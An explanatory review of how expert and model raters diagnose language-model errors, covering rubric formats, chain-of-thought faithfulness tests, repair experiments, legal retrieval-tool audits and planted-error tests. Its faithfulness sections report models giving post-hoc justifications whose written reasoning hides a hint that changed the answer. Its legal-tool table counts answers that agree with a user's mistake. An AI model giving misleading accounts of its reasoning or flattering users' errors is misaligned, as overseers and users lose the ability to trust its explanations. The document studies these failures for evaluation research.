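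A less prominent result from the same study favors grades. The models overrated fewer passages when the researchers converted their four-level labels to yes-or-no afterwards than when they were asked for a yes or no directly. The human standard counted a passage that was only "related" to the query as not relevant. With four options, a model could label such a passage "related" instead of having to guess whether it counted as relevant.

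Other studies favor two levels over three, but the advantage is easy to overstate. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared model judges with people who checked research reports against a list of criteria. Agreement, measured by macro F1 (a judge's accuracy averaged over the categories), was 0.73 on average with two levels and 0.55 when the judges could also give partial credit. A judge who guessed would score about 0.5 with two equally common categories and 0.33 with three, so much of the gap would exist even if the judges were equally good at both tasks.

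Dev and colleagues left the human grades as they were and varied how much a model judged at a time. In the simplest method, the model read one rubric and gave one grade. In "criteria decomposition", it rated subcriteria, and software combined the results. In the "list of items" method, it checked each required item separately, with a yes or no, and software added up the points. The team measured the average distance between the model's grade and the human grade, as a percentage of the scale:

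| Task | Judge | One rubric | Split into criteria or items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | GPT-4o | 11.9% | 15.5% (criteria) |
| Replies to harmful requests | GPT-4o | 10.5% | 19.6% (criteria) |
| Biology questions | GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% (items) |
| Biology questions | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% (items) |

Criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric for all five judges on both tasks where Dev and colleagues tried it. The list of items did worse for all five judges on a DNA-ordering task, but better for the three smaller models on the biology questions. The team suggests that small models struggle to check many items at once. With only 48 biology questions, several of these differences could be due to chance.

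This result doesn't count against HealthBench's method, because physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, whereas a model wrote the essay subcriteria and software chose their weights using artificial examples. Experts had also given each essay one overall grade, so a judge with one rubric was doing the same task as the experts. Narrow criteria seem to work when they match what the experts care about. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an evaluation of health assistants, a judge with a tree of yes-or-no criteria had a kappa of 0.787 with six experts, compared with 0.431 for a more general scoring method.

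Greater agreement among model judges does not necessarily mean greater agreement with experts. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) replaced general quality scores with a fixed checklist, which raised the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82, but it did not compare the judges with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the wording of rubrics and compared model judges with experts. On a set of text summaries, the judges agreed more with one another, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change.

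### Which results apply to expert ratings?

None of these studies of model judges shows how the form of the rating affects agreement between experts. Li and colleagues did not choose their raters for expertise, and Yu and colleagues' passages were not answers. Dev and colleagues used expert grades as a fixed target, so the errors in their study show how well models imitate experts.

The evidence from experts comes mainly from Wang and colleagues, Bologna and colleagues, and the HealthBench physicians. It supports merging grades that experts can't tell apart and, more weakly, rating facts sentence by sentence. But it doesn't show whether a yes-or-no form would make experts agree more. Wang and colleagues merged the grades after the experts had chosen them, and experts given only two options might have put the cutoff in different places, as Yu and colleagues' models did. To find out, researchers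 would need experts to rate the same answers on the same axes with both a yes-or-no form and a graded one, far enough apart that they don't remember their earlier ratings.

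## What can show the cause of an error when ratings cannot?

An expert rater sees only the text the model wrote, however many levels or axes the rating form has. If that text contains a bad inference, the expert can rightly record a reasoning error. But the model may have reached its answer some other way and then written a plausible justification for it.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

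*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a way to test which steps in a model's written reasoning affect its answers to medical exam questions. The model answers a question and writes out its reasoning. Researchers then blank out one step at a time and run the model again. If the answer changes, they count the missing step as causal.

Only about 10% of the models' reasoning steps had a causal effect on the answer, according to the review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026). Removing a step improved the answer about as often as it harmed it, which suggests that the models often justified their answers after the fact. But the 10% figure probably understates how much the reasoning matters, because a model may state the same fact in two steps, so that removing either one changes nothing, or it may infer the missing step from those around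 it.

Other tests change the question instead. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), adding a misleading hint to the prompt makes the model switch its answer to match, but its written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. An expert who read that reasoning would look for a wrong fact or a bad inference rather than the hint that caused the error.

However, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a model's written reasoning can omit a hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer, because a short text has to leave out much of what happens inside the model. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a hint test passed other tests. Models allowed to generate more text also mentioned the hint much more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

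Written reasoning is some evidence of what caused an error, but how much depends on the model and the task. Recent models also solve more hard problems with little visible reasoning, which leaves raters even less evidence.

### Three repairs for one wrong answer

A more direct way to find the cause is to change one thing and see whether the model answers correctly. GPT-4's colon cancer answer in Longwell and colleagues' study is a good candidate because its text fits all three error types. The patient's tumors were shrinking, but oxaliplatin had damaged her nerves. The oncologists wanted to stop only that drug, while GPT-4 recommended switching her to two drugs that target her cancer's mutation.

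Suppose that a researcher tried three repairs, one at a time:

| Repair | What a right answer would support | What would remain ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the question in plainer words, starting with the shrinking tumors | A comprehension error: the model had overlooked that the treatment was working | Putting this detail first also signals that it matters, which the model should have inferred |
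| Add that the trials of the two drugs enrolled patients whose cancer had grown despite treatment | A retrieval error: the model had failed to recall this fact | The fact may work as a hint against one option, and the model may have stored it all along |
| Add the intermediate result that only the oxaliplatin needs to stop | An error somewhere before this point | A misreading, a missing fact or a bad inference could each have caused it |

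The intermediate result is the least specific repair, because it replaces all the work that leads up to it. It is most useful after the other two repairs have failed. If it helps when neither the restated question nor the added fact did, a reasoning error is the most likely explanation. If it doesn't help either, the model may not know that the body converts capecitabine into fluorouracil, which it needs to know to pick the right option. That would be a retrieval error at a later step.

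A failed repair is weak evidence that the model did not make that type of error. If GPT-4 had both overlooked the shrinking tumors and failed to recall the trial fact, neither repair would have worked alone, and the researcher might have wrongly ruled out both errors. Multiple errors in one answer are probably common, since the expert in Liévin and colleagues' study found failures of about two skills in each wrong answer. The researcher should therefore also try the repairs in combination, which takes eight versions of the question for three repairs.

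Researchers also need to know how often the model corrects itself without an added fact. GPT-4 corrected more than half of its wrong cancer answers when it tried again, so one corrected answer is weak evidence that the added fact helped. Suppose the model is right in 6 of 20 runs on the original question, 7 of 20 with an irrelevant fact added, and 17 of 20 with the trial fact added. The trial fact then clearly improved the answers, though it might still have done so as a hint.

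### When ratings and repairs seem to disagree

Liévin and colleagues had an expert rate answers and also tested whether adding Wikipedia passages improved accuracy. The expert found wrong or insufficient knowledge in 74% of the wrong solutions. If those gaps had caused the errors and the passages had filled them all, accuracy on the US licensing questions would have risen from 46.0% to about 86%. It rose to 47.3%, or about 17 more right answers out of 1,273.

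That small gain, to 47.3%, was for answers without written reasoning, whereas the expert had rated step-by-step solutions. With step-by-step prompts, adding the passages raised average accuracy only from 46.1% to 46.4%, and accuracy fell for two of the five prompts. With one such prompt, the accuracy of Codex, a related model, dropped from 52.9% to 47.2% when the passages were added. Passages can evidently mislead a model as well as help it, so a small net gain may hide larger effects in both directions.

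These results don't show that the expert was wrong. Let *f* be the share of wrong answers that the missing fact would fix, and *h* the share of those for which the search found the fact. If the passages did no harm, then

gain in percentage points = 54 × *f* × *h*

because 54% of the answers were wrong to begin with. A gain of 1.3 points means that *f* × *h* is about 0.024. Perhaps the missing facts would have fixed 74% of the wrong answers, but the search found only 3% of them. Or perhaps the search found half of the facts, but they would have fixed only 5% of the wrong answers. In the first case the expert correctly identified the cause, and in the second most of the gaps were real but did not cause the error. The accuracy figures fit both.

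The first explanation is plausible because the search method was weak. The software split Wikipedia into overlapping 100-word passages and ranked them by the words they shared with the question and with an answer option, giving extra weight to words in the article's title. The exam questions average 117 words, many of which describe the patient. A passage can share many of those words without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

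In a better test, the expert would write down the missing fact for each of the 25 wrong solutions with a knowledge flag, and the researchers would give the model exactly that fact. Then *h* would be 1, and comparing the share of answers corrected this way with the share corrected on a simple second attempt would show how often the missing fact had mattered.

### Was the right text missing or misused?

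When a system uses document retrieval, its developers can log the search query, the retrieved texts and the passages that reached the model. An expert can then check, as Jiao and colleagues' diagnostic model does, whether those passages contained enough to answer the question. If they did, the model misused them; otherwise, the right text never reached it.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal research tools with 202 questions: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. They judged correctness separately from groundedness, meaning whether the cited sources support the answer. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is badly grounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and a yes-or-no rating of correctness would not show that.

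The team counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or if its citations did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over a sixth of the questions and Westlaw on a third. The researchers then compared the hallucinated answers with the lists of fetched documents to find likely causes:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
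| Poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply, such as an overruled case | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A wrong answer could have several causes. At face value, Lexis+ AI most needed a better search, while Westlaw needed a model that used its search results better. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. Westlaw had the right passage about a dispute over the online game *Second Life*, but reported the defendant's statement as the court's view.

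The *Second Life* mistake is a comprehension error as defined here, because the model misread a document it had been given. Magesh and colleagues call it a reasoning error, so the 61% for Westlaw probably mixes the two types.

A failed search may itself result from a reasoning error. For a question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, probably because it had not identified negligence as the real issue.

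The researchers could see which documents each tool had fetched, but not which passages reached the model. When Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court, they could not tell whether the excerpt lacked the key information or the model ignored it. Their kappa of 0.77, from a sample of 48 answers, measures agreement only on whether an answer was accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, so it doesn't show that two lawyers would agree on the causes. The percentages describe the tools as they were in spring 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying them to current versions.

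### Changing the documents on purpose

Researchers know which documents a model received if they chose the documents themselves. In *CARE-RAG*, Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025) wrote 33 questions about Written Exposure Therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients write about their trauma. They made 99 test items by pairing each question with three sets of passages: the right ones, the right ones mixed with distracting ones, and only misleading ones.

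Comparing a model's answers across these conditions should help locate the fault. If the model fails only when given misleading passages, its accuracy depends on what the search returns. If it fails even with the right passages, it has misused them. A model that succeeds in all three conditions may already know the answer, so the question is a poor test of how it uses documents.

The published results don't separate the three conditions. Thirteen of the 18 models in the results table got every multiple-choice question right, but scores on yes-or-no questions ranged from 0% to 90%. The multiple-choice scores are all multiples of 1/18, so they seem to come from 18 answers per model, although 18 questions in three conditions would give 54. It isn't clear which passages the models had when they gave those answers.

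A model judge also scored how well the passages supported each model's reasoning, from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.880 and got all the multiple-choice questions right. A small DeepSeek model scored 0.882 but got only 22% of them right. Its reasoning could have closely followed misleading passages, or its answers could have been in the wrong format, but readers can't tell without results for each condition.

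Two clinicians reviewed the answers and found that no model got every reasoning question right. They traced the errors to gray areas in the guidelines. For example, many models said that therapists may give feedback on a patient's writing in the first session. Therapists typically don't give specific feedback, but they may comment on how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting is legible. The right passage doesn't settle such a question, and some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of the guidelines.

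### Testing the raters with planted errors

All these methods look for the cause of a model's error. To find out whether raters can recognize an error type, researchers can instead plant errors of a known type in good answers. Take the earlier example of a patient who weighs 70 kg and needs 2 mg of a drug per kilogram, or 140 mg in total:

| Planted error | Altered answer |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | The patient weighs 35 kg and needs 2 mg per kilogram, so the dose is 70 mg. |
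| Retrieval | The patient weighs 70 kg and needs 4 mg per kilogram, so the dose is 280 mg. |
| Reasoning | The patient weighs 70 kg and needs 2 mg per kilogram, so the dose is 35 mg. |

Experts would rate these answers without knowing what had changed. They should also see answers with harmless edits, such as reordered sentences, because otherwise a rater who objects to every change would seem to detect every error.

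Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on seven model judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The researchers made small edits to scientific claims. Some edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made it sound more certain, for example by deleting "may". Harmless edits changed only things like formatting or word order.

The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They changed it more often when an edit broadened a claim (38.3%) than when it made a claim more certain (26.2%). The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the meaningful edits. These were mostly small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

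Planting only the intended error is difficult. Three people checked every edit without knowing which sentence was the original, and they confirmed the intended change in 246 of the 288 edits that were meant to matter. Two of the five types of edit meant to be harmless failed the check altogether. One of the two added phrases such as "as is well known", which some readers took as an extra claim.

Chen and colleagues planted exaggerations, not comprehension, retrieval or reasoning errors. They had people decide the correct verdicts but didn't test them as raters, so the study doesn't show how well human experts would do. Liévin and colleagues, Longwell and colleagues, and Roy and colleagues had experts label errors that models happened to make, so they had no known causes to check the labels against.

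A test with planted errors could also correct published error counts. Suppose that experts label 80% of planted retrieval errors correctly and call the rest reasoning errors. They label 60% of planted reasoning errors correctly and call the rest retrieval errors. In a real study, the same experts then sort 100 wrong answers into 60 retrieval errors and 40 reasoning errors. If *x* is the true number of retrieval errors, then

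0.8*x* + 0.4(100 − *x*) = 60

so *x* is 50. The two types were equally common, although the labels made retrieval errors look much more frequent.

This correction assumes that experts label planted errors the same way they label real ones, which are often messier. It also magnifies small differences in the labels. If the experts had labeled 65 of the answers as retrieval errors instead of 60, the corrected figure would have risen from 50 to 62.5.
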